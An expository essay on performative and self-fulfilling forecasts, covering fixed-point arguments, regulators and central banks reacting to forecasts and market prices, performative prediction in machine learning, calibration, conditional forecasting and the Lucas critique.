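The response function is hard to know. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know how far people will believe her, because each level of belief has its own true forecast. Suppose half the residents in the water example ignore the forecast and behave as if they had read "40 percent". The chance of a shortage becomes 0.8 − 0.25*p*. Publishing 60 percent now leads to a 65 percent chance of a shortage, and the true forecast is 64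 percent. Palacio-Vera quotes Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that the major difficulties of predicting social events are "those of private predictions". This seems too optimistic, because a forecaster who publishes her prediction of a water shortage has to understand her own reputation as well as rainfall and demand.

### When a policy-maker acts at a threshold

Continuity is a reasonable assumption when the outcome depends on many people, some of whom react more strongly than others, but it often fails when one official makes a yes-or-no choice.

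Suppose a bank has an 80 percent chance of failing if the regulator leaves it alone and a 10 percent chance if she rescues it, and she rescues it whenever the published forecast exceeds 50 percent. If the forecast is 80 percent, she rescues the bank and its chance of failing falls to 10 percent. If the forecast is 10 percent, she does nothing and the chance is 80 percent. No other forecast would be accurate either, because every forecast up to 50 percent leads to an 80 percent chance of failure and every higher one leads to a 10 percent chance.

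A published forecast can still come true if it is too low to trigger a reaction. If the bank had a 40 percent chance of failing without help, a forecast of 40 percent would come true, because the regulator wouldn't step in below 50 percent. A forecast can also come true if the reaction reinforces it. Suppose that depositors, rather than the regulator, react at 50 percent, and that their withdrawals raise the chance of failure from 10 percent to 80 percent. Then 10 percent and 80 percent are both true forecasts. A sudden reaction can rule out every true forecast only if it works against the forecast.

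A published forecast could still come true if the regulator acted less predictably. Suppose she never rescues the bank when the forecast chance of failure is 40 percent or less, always does at 60 percent or more, and in between does so with a probability that rises steadily. A forecast of about 49 percent is then true, and she rescues the bank about 44 percent of the time. But this would be a strange rescue policy, because it leaves the bank's survival partly to chance just to make the forecast accurate. It makes more sense to change the forecast. The forecaster can randomise what she publishes, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that accurate prediction is always possible in a sense suited to randomised forecasts. Or she can give the regulator the chance of failure both without a rescue, 80 percent, and with one, 10 percent.

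### Central banks and regulators that watch the market

Central banks run into the same problem if they set policy by other people's forecasts. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) examines proposals for a central bank to set policy so that private inflation forecasts stay on target. Suppose the target is 2 percent, and private forecasters can see a shock coming that will push inflation to 4 percent unless the bank acts. If they forecast 4 percent, the bank raises interest rates, inflation comes in at 2 percent and they are wrong. If they expect the bank to react and so forecast 2 percent, the bank sees no reason to act, inflation reaches 4 percent and they are also wrong.

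Bernanke and Woodford showed that strict targeting of this kind is typically incompatible with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which people's forecasts are right on average given what they know and how everyone responds. Policies close to strict targeting are also likely to work badly, and more general rules based on forecasts are prone to multiple equilibria. They concluded that a central bank may find private forecasts useful but must ultimately rely on its own model of how the economy works.

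In *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, Bernanke (2004) warned of a similar circularity in trying to deliver whatever policy the markets expect. He said this strategy "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors". He still thought market expectations were worth watching as a check on whether the central bank had explained itself.

Market prices are forecasts too, because traders pay for a share what they expect it to be worth. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) models a regulator or company board that looks at a firm's share price to decide whether to step in. In the model, traders know exactly how healthy the firm is, but the regulator has only a rough estimate.

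Suppose a bank is worth its health score without help and 20 more with it, and the regulator wants to help banks that score below 50. A bank that scores 45 is worth 65 if traders expect the regulator to help it. A bank that scores 65 and gets no help is also worth 65. The regulator can't tell from a price of 65 whether the bank scores 45 or 65.

If she has no other information, no set of prices is consistent with what she does. If the two banks have the same price, she has to treat them alike, but then one is worth 20 more than the other and their prices should differ. If every score has its own price, she can read each bank's score from its price and help exactly the banks below 50, but then the two banks are worth the same, so their prices should be the same. Bond and colleagues interpret the lack of an equilibrium as a breakdown in trading, in which dealers stop quoting prices for some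 firms because they would lose money.

The regulator can solve the problem with her own information. If her estimate is always within 10 points of the true score, she can tell a 45 from a 65, and there is an equilibrium in which she helps exactly the banks she wants to help. With a very precise estimate, this is the only equilibrium. If the possible error is just under 10 points, there are also equilibria in which she helps too many banks. If it is more than 10 points, no equilibrium exists in this example. So a regulator can't substitute market prices for examining banks. Bond and colleagues also suggest that she could watch the prices of several securities, publish what she knows, or set up a market for betting on whether she will intervene.

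As with thresholds, the direction of the reaction matters. If the regulator's intervention lowers the share price, for example because she sells a bank's assets cheaply to repay depositors, a weaker bank always has a lower share price than a healthier one. The regulator can then infer a bank's health from its share price alone.

Real prices also move for reasons unrelated to a bank's health. *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets* (Siemroth, 2018) adds this kind of noise and finds that prices can still be self-defeating, although noise sometimes helps. In a setting like Bernanke and Woodford's, noise keeps prices from revealing everything informed traders know. Those traders can still profit from their knowledge, so they keep trading on it and prices stay informative. The model also suggests that reacting to prices works better when the policy has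 a smaller effect on the asset's value, which is a problem for rescues because they are meant to have a large effect.

The same problem can arise when a company asks its staff to bet on its projects. An employee who bets that a project will finish late could lose money because managers notice the odds and add staff. Siemroth (2021), in *When can decision makers learn from financial market prices?*, shows that traders in some corporate prediction markets lose money in this way when they reveal what they know, and explains how to redesign those markets.

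### Several true forecasts

When people's reactions reinforce a forecast, there may be too many true forecasts instead of none. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run is

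*R*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The term after the minus sign is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all remain accurate once published. The forecasts of 10 and 90 percent are stable because the slopes there are 0.4 and 0.64, so repeated revision corrects a small mistake. At 60 percent the slope is 1.225, so revision makes a small mistake worse. A forecast of 55 percent produces a chance of about 54 percent, and further revisions fall towards 10, while a forecast of 65 percent produces about 66 percent, and further revisions rise towards 90. Moving only halfway each time, which worked for the traffic jam, just slows the drift.

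Forecasts of a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of a run would each be true if published, so the forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Yet her choice determines how likely the run is. She can't stay neutral by publishing the chance of a run if nobody read a forecast. If that were 25 percent, announcing it would lower the chance to about 20 percent and the forecast would be wrong. Paying her for accuracy doesn't make her neutral either, since some true forecasts earn better scores than others.

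Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty, because readers can rely on a number that is still right after they have seen it. They accept that a forecaster should also pick good fixed points over bad ones. They also mention using such an AI forecaster only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. Nearly everyone would want the 10 percent forecast for a bank run. But in an election where voters flock to the expected winner, each party would want a different forecast, and the forecaster would have no impartial way to choose.

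Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, and people who do the opposite "hermits", such as drivers trying to avoid a jam. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she can make a correct public forecast even when she couldn't have made a correct private one. She doesn't need to know what depositors would have done without her forecast, because they will do what she predicts. She is limited mainly by her credibility. With enough hermits in the group, she can make a correct public forecast if she can make a correct private one. In his model, she doesn't need to know how much people believe her, because they learn from their own forecasting errors.

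Markets can have several self-consistent outcomes and no forecaster to choose among them. *Market Based Mechanisms* (2021) warns that when policy depends on prices, this could make prices volatile for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy.

### Objections to the theorem

Some critics object to the theorem's use of continuous quantities. The physicist John Barrow wrote in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". For example, a person either votes or stays at home.

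The objection is right about a single decision, as the bank rescue shows, but it matters much less for a large group. Suppose a traffic service forecasts what share of 1,000 drivers will take a certain road, and each driver avoids the road if the forecast is above some personal limit. If the limits are all different, the share falls by a tenth of a percentage point at a time as the forecast rises, so some forecast will be within a tenth of a point of the actual share. If every driver has the same limit of 50 percent, either all of them take the road or none do, and no forecast is close. The theorem is therefore a good guide for a large group unless everyone in it follows the same rule.

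Another objection is that mathematics can't establish what is possible in society. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that Simon's proof rests mainly on its assumptions about how people behave, rather than on its mathematics. The proof is also arguably unnecessary, since published election forecasts have come true before.

A defender of the theorem can accept much of this. The theorem doesn't show that any real response function is continuous; that takes evidence. But it is a proper answer to Morgenstern, and a stronger one than past successes, since a published forecast may have come true only because few voters paid attention to it.

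*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that in economies where people trade under uncertainty, there may be no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecast uses a very narrow class of data. This holds even in economies that are otherwise well behaved. Statistically correct means roughly that the forecast gets the probabilities right, even though individual outcomes vary.

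A tiny change in a forecast can cause a large change in behaviour when the forecast reveals some of the data behind it, even if every trader responds smoothly to what they know. Traders who see the same forecast in two situations can't tell them apart and will act the same in both, but if the forecasts differ even slightly, traders can tell which situation they are in and will act differently in each.

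Jordan's result is consistent with the 1954 theorem, which assumes a continuous response. But it makes that assumption look less safe, because continuity can fail in an ordinary market even when no regulator acts at a threshold. The result is theoretical, so we can't infer from it how often real economies lack a correct forecast. But finance ministries and central banks use as much data as they can get, so they can't count on the exception for narrow data.

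## Learning from data that earlier forecasts have shaped

Forecasters rarely know the response function, so they have to learn from outcomes that earlier forecasts may have changed. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default, and charges the riskier ones more interest. The higher payments push some of them into default. When the bank updates its model, it uses data that include defaults the old model helped to cause.

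Most machine-learning theory assumes that data come from a fixed source that a model's predictions can't alter. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and three co-authors dropped that assumption and named the resulting problem performative prediction. Two of the co-authors, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, explain the framework in a later survey.

### A model and the data it produces

A model here is a rule that turns information about a case, such as a borrower's income, into a prediction. The model's adjustable settings are denoted θ. A data point *z* consists of the information about one case and its outcome. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures the model's error on that case, for example as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Risk(θ, *Q*) is the model's average loss on data from a source *Q*.

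The new ingredient is the distribution map, *D*. For each model θ, *D*(θ) describes the data that appear once people use that model. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(θ)).

The model appears twice in this formula because it makes the predictions and also changes the data.

A model θ is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. For every alternative θ′,

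Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, *D*(θ)).

It is performatively optimal if no alternative would have a smaller loss on the data that the alternative would produce:

Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, *D*(θ′)).

The two conditions differ only in the last symbol, but the second is much harder to check. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that anyone can test whether a model is stable by fitting alternatives to the data it has produced. Testing whether it is optimal would require knowing what data every other model would have produced.

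The fuel shortage from the previous section shows how far apart the performatively stable and optimal forecasts can be. The "model" is a single published probability *p*, and the chance of a shortage is 0.3 + 0.5*p*. A forecast of 60 percent is stable, because shortages then happen 60 percent of the time and no other number fits those data better. The average squared error is 0.3 − 0.1*p*, which is 0.24 for the stable forecast and smallest, at 0.20, for a forecast of 100 percent. The higher forecast frightens more motorists into filling their tanks and raises the chance of a shortage to 80 percent. The performatively optimal forecast, which is optimal only in the sense of minimizing the loss, therefore overstates the risk by 20 points and makes the shortage more likely.

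### When retraining settles down

Organisations usually deal with changing data by retraining. They fit a new model to the latest data, put it to use, collect the data that result, and fit again. Perdomo and his co-authors proved that this process converges to a single performatively stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, measures how much the data change when the model changes. If the settings of two models are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε*d*. This difference is the smallest average distance you would have to move the points in one set of data to turn it into the other.

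The other two quantities describe the loss. The average loss is like a bowl, with the best-fitting model at the bottom. The strong convexity, γ, is the bowl's minimum curvature, so the slope at a distance *d* from the bottom is at least γ*d*. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope changes with the data, so if the data points move by *d*, the slope at any given place changes by at most β*d*.

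The proof compares two models that start a distance *d* apart. Their data differ by at most ε*d*, so the slopes of their two bowls differ by at most βε*d* at any point. The first bowl's slope is zero at its bottom, so the second bowl's slope there is at most βε*d*. Since slopes grow by at least γ per unit of distance, the bottom of the second bowl is at most βε*d*/γ away. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below one, repeated retraining converges by Banach's theorem. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds bring the model at least a thousand times closer to its limit.

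For a single probability scored by half its squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the data must react less than one for one to the forecast. The forecaster's drafts converged for the fuel and water shortages, which met this same condition, but not for the traffic jam, which didn't.

Retraining may never settle if any of the three conditions fails. A weak reaction isn't enough, for example, if the loss lacks strong convexity. Suppose the chance of a water shortage is still 0.9 − 0.5*p*, but the forecaster scores herself by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square. The best fit is then 100 percent if shortages happen more than half the time, and 0 if they happen less often than that. Publishing 100 percent lowers the chance of a shortage to 40 percent, so retraining gives 0. Publishing 0 raises the chance to 90 percent, so retraining gives 100 percent again.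 She will alternate between the two forever, even though the public reacts no more strongly than before.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also cover the more realistic case in which the forecaster sees only samples of data. A model that she adjusts after every new case still converges under the same condition on ε, as long as the adjustments shrink over time. She can also collect more data before each release. Frequent releases work well when reactions are weak. When reactions are stronger, releasing rarely and fitting each model more carefully works better, although it takes more data overall.

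### Learning and steering

Convergence is no guarantee of a good model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which retraining leads to the worst model available. The model is a single number θ, every data point equals εθ, and the loss is −βθ*z* + (γ/2)θ². The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

When γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, the convergence condition is satisfied. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model approaches zero. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so each retraining makes the model worse.

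This result depends heavily on the choice of loss. With these numbers, the loss is half the squared error, (θ − *z*)²/2, without its *z*²/2 term. Leaving that term out is harmless in ordinary machine learning, where the model can't affect *z*, but here the model does affect it. If we put the term back, the performative risk becomes θ²/32 and zero is the best model. So the example proves that a stable model can be bad, but it is weak evidence that retraining often goes wrong in practice. An earlier result also shows that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε, so it is small when people barely react.

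Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of reducing performative risk. If φ is the model in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on current data, which a forecaster reduces by learning about the world as it is. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from changing the data, which the survey calls steering. In the fuel example, switching the forecast from 60 to 100 percent would raise the error on current data from 0.24 to 0.40, because the new forecast describes motorists' current behavior less accurately. Steering would then reduce the error by 0.20, because the extra shortages make the outcome easier to predict. The net reduction of 0.04 would come entirely from causing shortages.

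How much a forecaster can steer depends on her reach. Morgenstern noticed in 1928 that a monopoly forecast has a different effect from several competing ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner formalize this with performative power, which measures how far a firm can shift people's data, on average, by changing its algorithm. Under suitable conditions, performative power limits how much the firm can gain from steering. By this reasoning, an official forecast that every newspaper reports offers more scope for steering than one of ten private forecasts, and its error rate is a less reliable sign of how well the forecaster understands the economy.

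Researchers disagree about whether to welcome steering. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two views that Khosrowi distinguishes. The appraisal view holds that the influence of predictions can be good, while the mitigation view holds that forecasters should model people's reactions and correct for them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let values shape models in ways that undermine the models' credibility, and the second may give up real benefits.

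The fuel example illustrates his worry about the first view. A forecaster who wants to prevent shortages could replace squared error with a loss that counts them. The best forecast would then be 0. Publishing it would lower the chance of a shortage to 30 percent, but only by giving motorists false information.

### Calibration by randomising

Like the 1954 theorem, the retraining theorem doesn't cover decision-makers who act at a threshold. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed level. Perdomo's 2025 paper *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* avoids this limitation by letting the forecaster randomise, and proves that she can then always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however abruptly outcomes respond to them. The proof assumes that outcomes lie in a bounded range and that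 a forecast can change the outcome but not the information it was based on.

The method uses algorithms that computer scientists designed for forecasting against a hostile opponent. In each round the forecaster announces a number, and the opponent sees it and chooses an outcome to make it look wrong. The algorithms still keep her record calibrated over many rounds. A public that merely reacts to forecasts can't be harder to handle than an opponent trying to defeat them, so the algorithms also work for performative forecasts, and the forecaster doesn't need to know the response function.

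One of these algorithms, K29, checks each number it might publish against its past errors on similar cases with similar forecasts. If outcomes tended to be higher than those forecasts, it tries a higher number, and if they tended to be lower, it tries a lower one. It publishes a number at which the past errors cancel out, or an extreme of 0 or 100 percent if the errors all point that way. After many rounds, the forecaster can make her final forecasts by choosing at random among the rules the algorithm used in those rounds.

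In the bank-rescue example, the bank fails 80 percent of the time after forecasts of up to 50 percent and 10 percent of the time after higher ones. Suppose the forecaster publishes 50.1 percent with probability 3/7 and 49.9 percent with probability 4/7. The bank's overall chance of failing is

3/7 × 10% + 4/7 × 80% = 50%,

and her average forecast is also 50 percent, to within 0.02 points. She is calibrated in the sense that the theorem requires, which allows only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. Someone who looked at the 50.1 percent forecasts separately would find that only 10 percent of those banks failed.

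This forecast is useless to the regulator because the difference between 49.9 and 50.1 percent contains no information about the bank. The forecaster picks between the two numbers at random, and she steps in or not depending on which one she sees, so chance decides which banks she rescues. If she realised this and stopped reacting, every bank would have an 80 percent chance of failing and the forecasts would no longer be calibrated.

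"Efficiently" means that the computing time stays manageable and the error shrinks at a good rate as forecasts accumulate. For a single test of calibration, such as whether forecasts match outcomes on average, K29 keeps the gap below 1/√*n* after *n* forecasts. That limit is 10 percentage points after 100 forecasts and 5 after 400. A school system can make 400 predictions in a day, but a central bank that publishes one forecast a quarter would take 100 years to make that many.

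### Why calibration is not enough

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a large average error. Suppose the chance of an event always equals the published forecast, so that *R*(*p*) = *p* and every forecast is calibrated. The average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent, 0.09 for 10 or 90 percent, and zero for 0 or 100 percent. A forecaster who always announces 50 percent is therefore perfectly calibrated but has the largest average squared error possible in this case.

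Perdomo's paper uses a variation on this in which no single forecast matches the chance it produces. For forecasts up to 50 percent, the chance of the event is one percentage point above the forecast, and for higher forecasts it is one point below. A forecaster can still be calibrated by announcing 50 percent half the time and a number very slightly above it the other half. Her average squared error is then about 0.25, and her forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. If she announced 0 or 100 percent instead, the chance would be 1 or 99 percent respectively, and her average squared error would be 0.01.

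The paper also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, forecasts that pass a suitable set of calibration tests are performatively stable. Algorithms that aim for calibration therefore have the same limitation as retraining. They find forecasts that fit the data those forecasts produce, but they don't account for how much better other forecasts might do on the data that those others would produce.

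Perdomo concludes that good forecasters have to steer outcomes. That follows if accuracy is all that matters, but accuracy doesn't determine which outcome to steer toward. Announcing 0 or 100 percent gives the same error of 0.01. The bank run example had the same problem, since several forecasts were true.

### What past data cannot reveal

A forecaster who wants to steer, or just to correct for people's reactions, has to know how they react. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves that past data may contain no information about this, using a simple model of a market:

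*Y* = μ(*H*) + β*A* + noise.

*H* is the market's history, μ(*H*) is the outcome expected from that history, *A* is the action traders take because of a forecast, and β is the effect of that action (a different β from the one in the retraining theorem). While nobody acts on the forecasts, *A* is zero and the term β*A* disappears, so the data look the same whatever β is, and collecting more of them doesn't help to estimate it. Once people act, the forecast's error depends on β. A finance ministry that had kept its forecasts secret for fifty years could know exactly how accurate they had been without knowing what would happen if it published them.

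The model with the better track record can even be the wrong one to choose. In Schmitt's example, a bold model predicts that the price will move by the full amount a signal indicates, and a cautious one predicts a quarter of that. When nobody trades on the predictions, the bold model's average squared error is 0.25 and the cautious model's is 0.81. When traders use a model, their trades push the price against its prediction, which affects the bold model's error more. The cautious model becomes the more accurate one once adoption reaches about 0.44 on Schmitt's scale. At an adoption level of 1, the bold model's error is 2.07 and the cautious model's is 0.42.

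These numbers come from an invented market, and the proofs cover only simple, short-term reactions. Schmitt shows that a track record is a reasonable guide when reactions are small. When they aren't, the forecaster needs data in which people's actions varied for reasons unrelated to the outcome, for example because a firm introduced a model in stages or at random.

Records from a time when people did act on forecasts are more informative, but they may not be enough. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study the natural approach of using the old prediction as an additional input when predicting the outcome. Suppose a school predicts that each pupil will get the same exam mark as last year and tells the teachers, and the marks turn out as predicted. Last year's mark may capture everything that matters, or it may account for half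 of this year's mark and the teachers' expectations for the other half. The data fit both explanations equally well, because all pupils with the same mark last year received the same prediction.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effect of predictions can be separated from everything else. In the simplest, the predictions include some randomness, so similar pupils receive different ones. Comparing these pupils shows the effect only of predictions in the range the school tried.

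A prediction rule can also be more complicated than the relationship it models. If without the predictions marks would rise in a straight line with last year's mark, but the school's predictions follow a curve, any curve in the results must come from the predictions. This inference holds only if the analyst is right that the underlying relationship is simple.

Analysts can also estimate the effect of predictions that come in categories, such as "at risk" and "not at risk", by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off, who are nearly identical apart from the label. To estimate the effect on pupils far from the cut-off, they have to assume that the label has the same effect on everyone.

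Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on US census income data with simulated reactions to the predictions. They trained a model on 200,000 cases and tested it on data shaped by a new set of predictions. When the old predictions were a fixed linear function of the other information, including them gave worse results than leaving them out. In each of the three favourable situations, including them worked about as well as training on the new data, and even a little randomness was enough. These tests are good evidence that the method can recover an effect of the assumed form, but they don't show that real reactions have that form. The method also works only if someone recorded the predictions, and few public datasets include them.

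### How far this applies to national policy

Most of this research concerns predictions about individuals. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 studies published since 2019. They mention climate forecasts that inform policy, but their running examples are hospital models that predict readmissions and deaths. Kehrenberg and colleagues build their 2026 survey around bank loans, high-school graduation and car navigation. The closest thing to a policy test is an evaluation of Wisconsin's statewide system for predicting which pupils will drop out, which also makes a separate prediction for each pupil. Researchers have therefore tested the theory very little on national policy.

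Some of this work may not transfer to forecasts of a whole economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a single macroeconomic forecast affects everyone, whereas their framework deals with many individual predictions. When a central bank publishes one inflation forecast, there is no group of similar people who saw a different number. The forecast varies only over time, and the economy also changes over time, so the forecast's effect is hard to isolate. The bank could add random noise to its forecasts to learn how people respond, but that would mislead the public. Accidents such as FiveThirtyEight's faulty House forecast provide some of the same variation, but they are rare and analysts can't choose when they happen.

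People also influence one another. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, which is reasonable for many medical predictions but not for a bank run or a fuel shortage. An experiment that gave a few motorists an alarming forecast would measure how much extra fuel they bought, but not what happens when everyone sees the forecast and the queues become another reason to buy.

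The basic framework also assumes that people react to a model in the same way no matter how many times it has been used. Cape Town's residents would probably respond differently to a second Day Zero warning, having seen the first one pass without the taps running dry. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite newer work that allows for memory and for a loss of trust after bad predictions, but there are only a handful of national episodes from which to estimate how quickly trust fades.

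Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that forecasters who understand how people will react to a forecast well enough to simulate it can also test as many models as they like in the simulation before using one on real people. For national policy, however, usually nobody has been able to measure that reaction, so a simulation would have to rely on assumptions about it.

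## Forecasting each policy option separately

A forecaster who can't measure how people will react to her forecast can try to make the reaction matter less by forecasting the outcome of each policy separately, which is called conditional forecasting. In the bank example, the regulator could rely on a pair of conditional forecasts even though no single forecast could come true.

Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which, as with the bank, every forecast is wrong. Officials read a forecast of the chance that cases will be high. If it is above 50 percent, they impose social distancing, which always keeps cases low. Otherwise they do nothing, and cases are always high.

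Now suppose the forecaster publishes two forecasts: cases will certainly be high without distancing and certainly low with it. Officials compare the two and choose distancing, and cases stay low. If they had done nothing, cases would have been high, as she predicted. Both forecasts are correct whichever option the officials choose.

Boeken and colleagues also mention a simpler solution from the Covid-19 pandemic. A group forecasting cases in Germany and Poland looked only a short time ahead, so that new measures would have little effect before the date being forecast. This protects accuracy, but it doesn't help officials decide which measures to take.

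### When a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed

In the epidemic example, the forecast influences the choice of policy, and the policy influences the number of cases. There is no other link between the forecast and the cases. Once you know whether officials imposed distancing, finding out what the forecast was tells you nothing more about how many cases to expect. In the language of statistics, the policy screens off the forecast from the outcome. If *F* is the forecast, *A* the policy and *Y* the outcome, this means that

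*P*(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = *P*(*Y* | *A*).

The term do(*F*) means publishing the forecast *F*. The left side gives the chances of each outcome under policy *A* after publication, and the right side gives them without reference to any forecast. The equation therefore holds when what the forecaster publishes does not change the chances under a given policy.

Suppose you know only which things can influence which, and that no hidden factor influences both the policy and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that you can then be sure a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if the policy screens off the forecast from the outcome.

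For the first half of the proof, suppose the forecast can affect the outcome only through the policy. Then the chances under each policy don't depend on what the forecaster publishes, and she only has to report them. For the second half, suppose the forecast can also affect the outcome directly, for example because the public reads it. The public might then keep cases low under every policy if the forecast gives a rise a 100% chance under at least one policy, and let cases rise under every policy otherwise. In the first case, each forecast of a 100% chance is wrong. In the second, the forecast for every policy is wrong, because a rise is certain and the forecast gives it less than a 100% chance.

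No real public is this contrary. Without screening off, a correct conditional forecast may still exist, but the forecaster can't count on that unless she knows something about how people react.

A conditional forecast also covers policies that nobody will carry out, so Boeken and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correctness. A forecast is observationally correct if it is right about every policy officials might still choose after seeing it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the policies they have no chance of choosing.

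A forecast can be observationally correct and still do harm. Suppose the current policy carries a 30 percent risk that hospitals will be overwhelmed, and a new policy would lower it to 10 percent. A forecaster reports 30 percent for the current policy and 50 percent for the new one. Officials keep the current policy, and the outcomes match her 30 percent forecast. No amount of data from the current policy will show that the new one was better. Paying the forecaster for accuracy doesn't solve this by itself, since nobody can check her forecast for the rejected policy.

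Conditional forecasts can make it easier to learn from data that earlier forecasts have shaped. Boeken and colleagues show that, with enough data, one round of retraining gives a correct and performatively stable model if two conditions hold. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the policy chosen, and officials must sometimes choose each policy whatever the forecast is. Officials' reactions to the forecast then change how often each policy appears in the data, but not what happens under it. The second condition could hold in a school system that tries several kinds of support every year, but not for a government that has never closed its schools in an epidemic.

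### How the condition fails

Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that screening off may be hard to justify in practice. It fails most obviously when the public reacts to the forecast directly. Suppose officials decide against distancing, and the chance of overwhelmed hospitals would be 70 percent if nobody had seen a forecast. For every 10 points of risk the forecaster announces for this policy, people become cautious enough to lower the real risk by 4 points. If she announces 70 percent, the risk falls to 42 percent. Her forecast is 28 points too high, even though she knew which policy officials would choose and what the risk would have been if nobody had seen it.

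The forecast that comes true is 50 percent, because 70 − 0.4 × 50 = 50. So even for a single policy, the forecaster again has to find a fixed point, which requires knowing how the public will respond.

The choice between 70 and 50 percent also affects how much distancing appears to help. Suppose distancing would hold the risk at 40 percent whatever forecast people read. Officials would see a benefit of 30 percentage points if they compared this with 70 percent, but only 10 if they compared it with 50 percent. The smaller figure is accurate if the forecast is published, but it depends on people protecting themselves and leaves out the burden of doing so.

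The forecaster could make the public's behaviour part of the condition, and forecast what would happen if officials did nothing and people halved their contacts. That forecast might be correct, but officials can't choose whether people halve their contacts, so they still wouldn't know what to expect if they did nothing.

Officials can also break the condition by putting less effort into a policy they expect to fail. Suppose the law requires a ministry to run a job-training scheme. If the forecast is that 30 percent of trainees will find work, the ministry assigns its least experienced staff, and 30 percent do. If the forecast is 60 percent, it assigns its best staff, and 60 percent do. Either forecast would be accurate and would look like a fact about the scheme, although the difference comes from the staffing. The forecaster can fix this by treating staffing as part of the policy and forecasting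 each staffing level separately.

A harder problem is a hidden common cause, something the forecaster can't see that influences both the choice of policy and the outcome. Suppose officials learn from confidential hospital reports whether a wave of infections is severe or mild, and severe and mild waves are equally common. The table gives the chance, in percent, that hospitals are overwhelmed.

| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
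|---|---|---|
| With distancing | 40 | 10 |
| Without distancing | 80 | 20 |

Distancing halves the risk in both kinds of wave. But if officials impose it only in severe waves, the records will show a 40 percent risk with distancing and a 20 percent risk without it, as if distancing doubled the risk. A forecaster who publishes these numbers describes the past correctly, but if officials believe her and stop distancing, they will face severe waves without protection, and the overall risk will be 50 percent instead of the 20 percent she forecast. The 20 percent figure was correct only while officials skipped distancing because a wave was mild, and her forecast gives them a different reason to skip it.

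If the forecaster can see the hospital reports, she can make separate forecasts for severe and mild waves. Boeken and colleagues extend their theorem to forecasts that use background information in this way. If she can't see the reports, she needs past cases in which something unrelated to the severity of the wave, such as a lottery or a court ruling, determined the policy.

Finally, one label can cover many ways of carrying out a policy. "Distancing" might mean closing nightclubs or closing schools. This is harmless if the forecast doesn't affect which version officials choose, because the forecaster can then report an average over the versions. But if an alarming forecast for "no distancing" makes officials choose a stricter version of distancing, the outcome under "distancing" depends on the forecast and the condition fails. Narrower labels help, but the number of forecasts grows quickly,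 since a plan with ten yes-or-no details has 1,024 versions.

### The Lucas critique

Economists call a version of the label problem the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that models fitted to past data are a poor guide to the effects of new policies, because people's behaviour in those data depended on what policy they expected. When the policy changes, their expectations and behaviour change too, and the relationships in the model no longer hold.

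The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose people have come to expect inflation of 2 percent. Whenever inflation has reached 3 percent, unemployment has been half a point below its usual 5 percent, because firms mistook a general rise in prices for demand for their own products and hired more workers. A model fitted to this record implies that holding inflation at 6 percent would cut unemployment to 3 percent. But once people realise what the central bank is doing, they expect 6 percent. Firms no longer make that mistake, and unemployment returns to 5 percent.

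People in this example react to the policy itself and don't have to read a forecast, so the critique isn't strictly about performative forecasts. The forecaster's mistake was to treat "6 percent inflation" as one policy, when it could be either a one-off surprise or a permanent rule. If she makes a forecast for the permanent rule, and people react only to the rule, her forecast can still affect the outcome only by influencing which policy is chosen.

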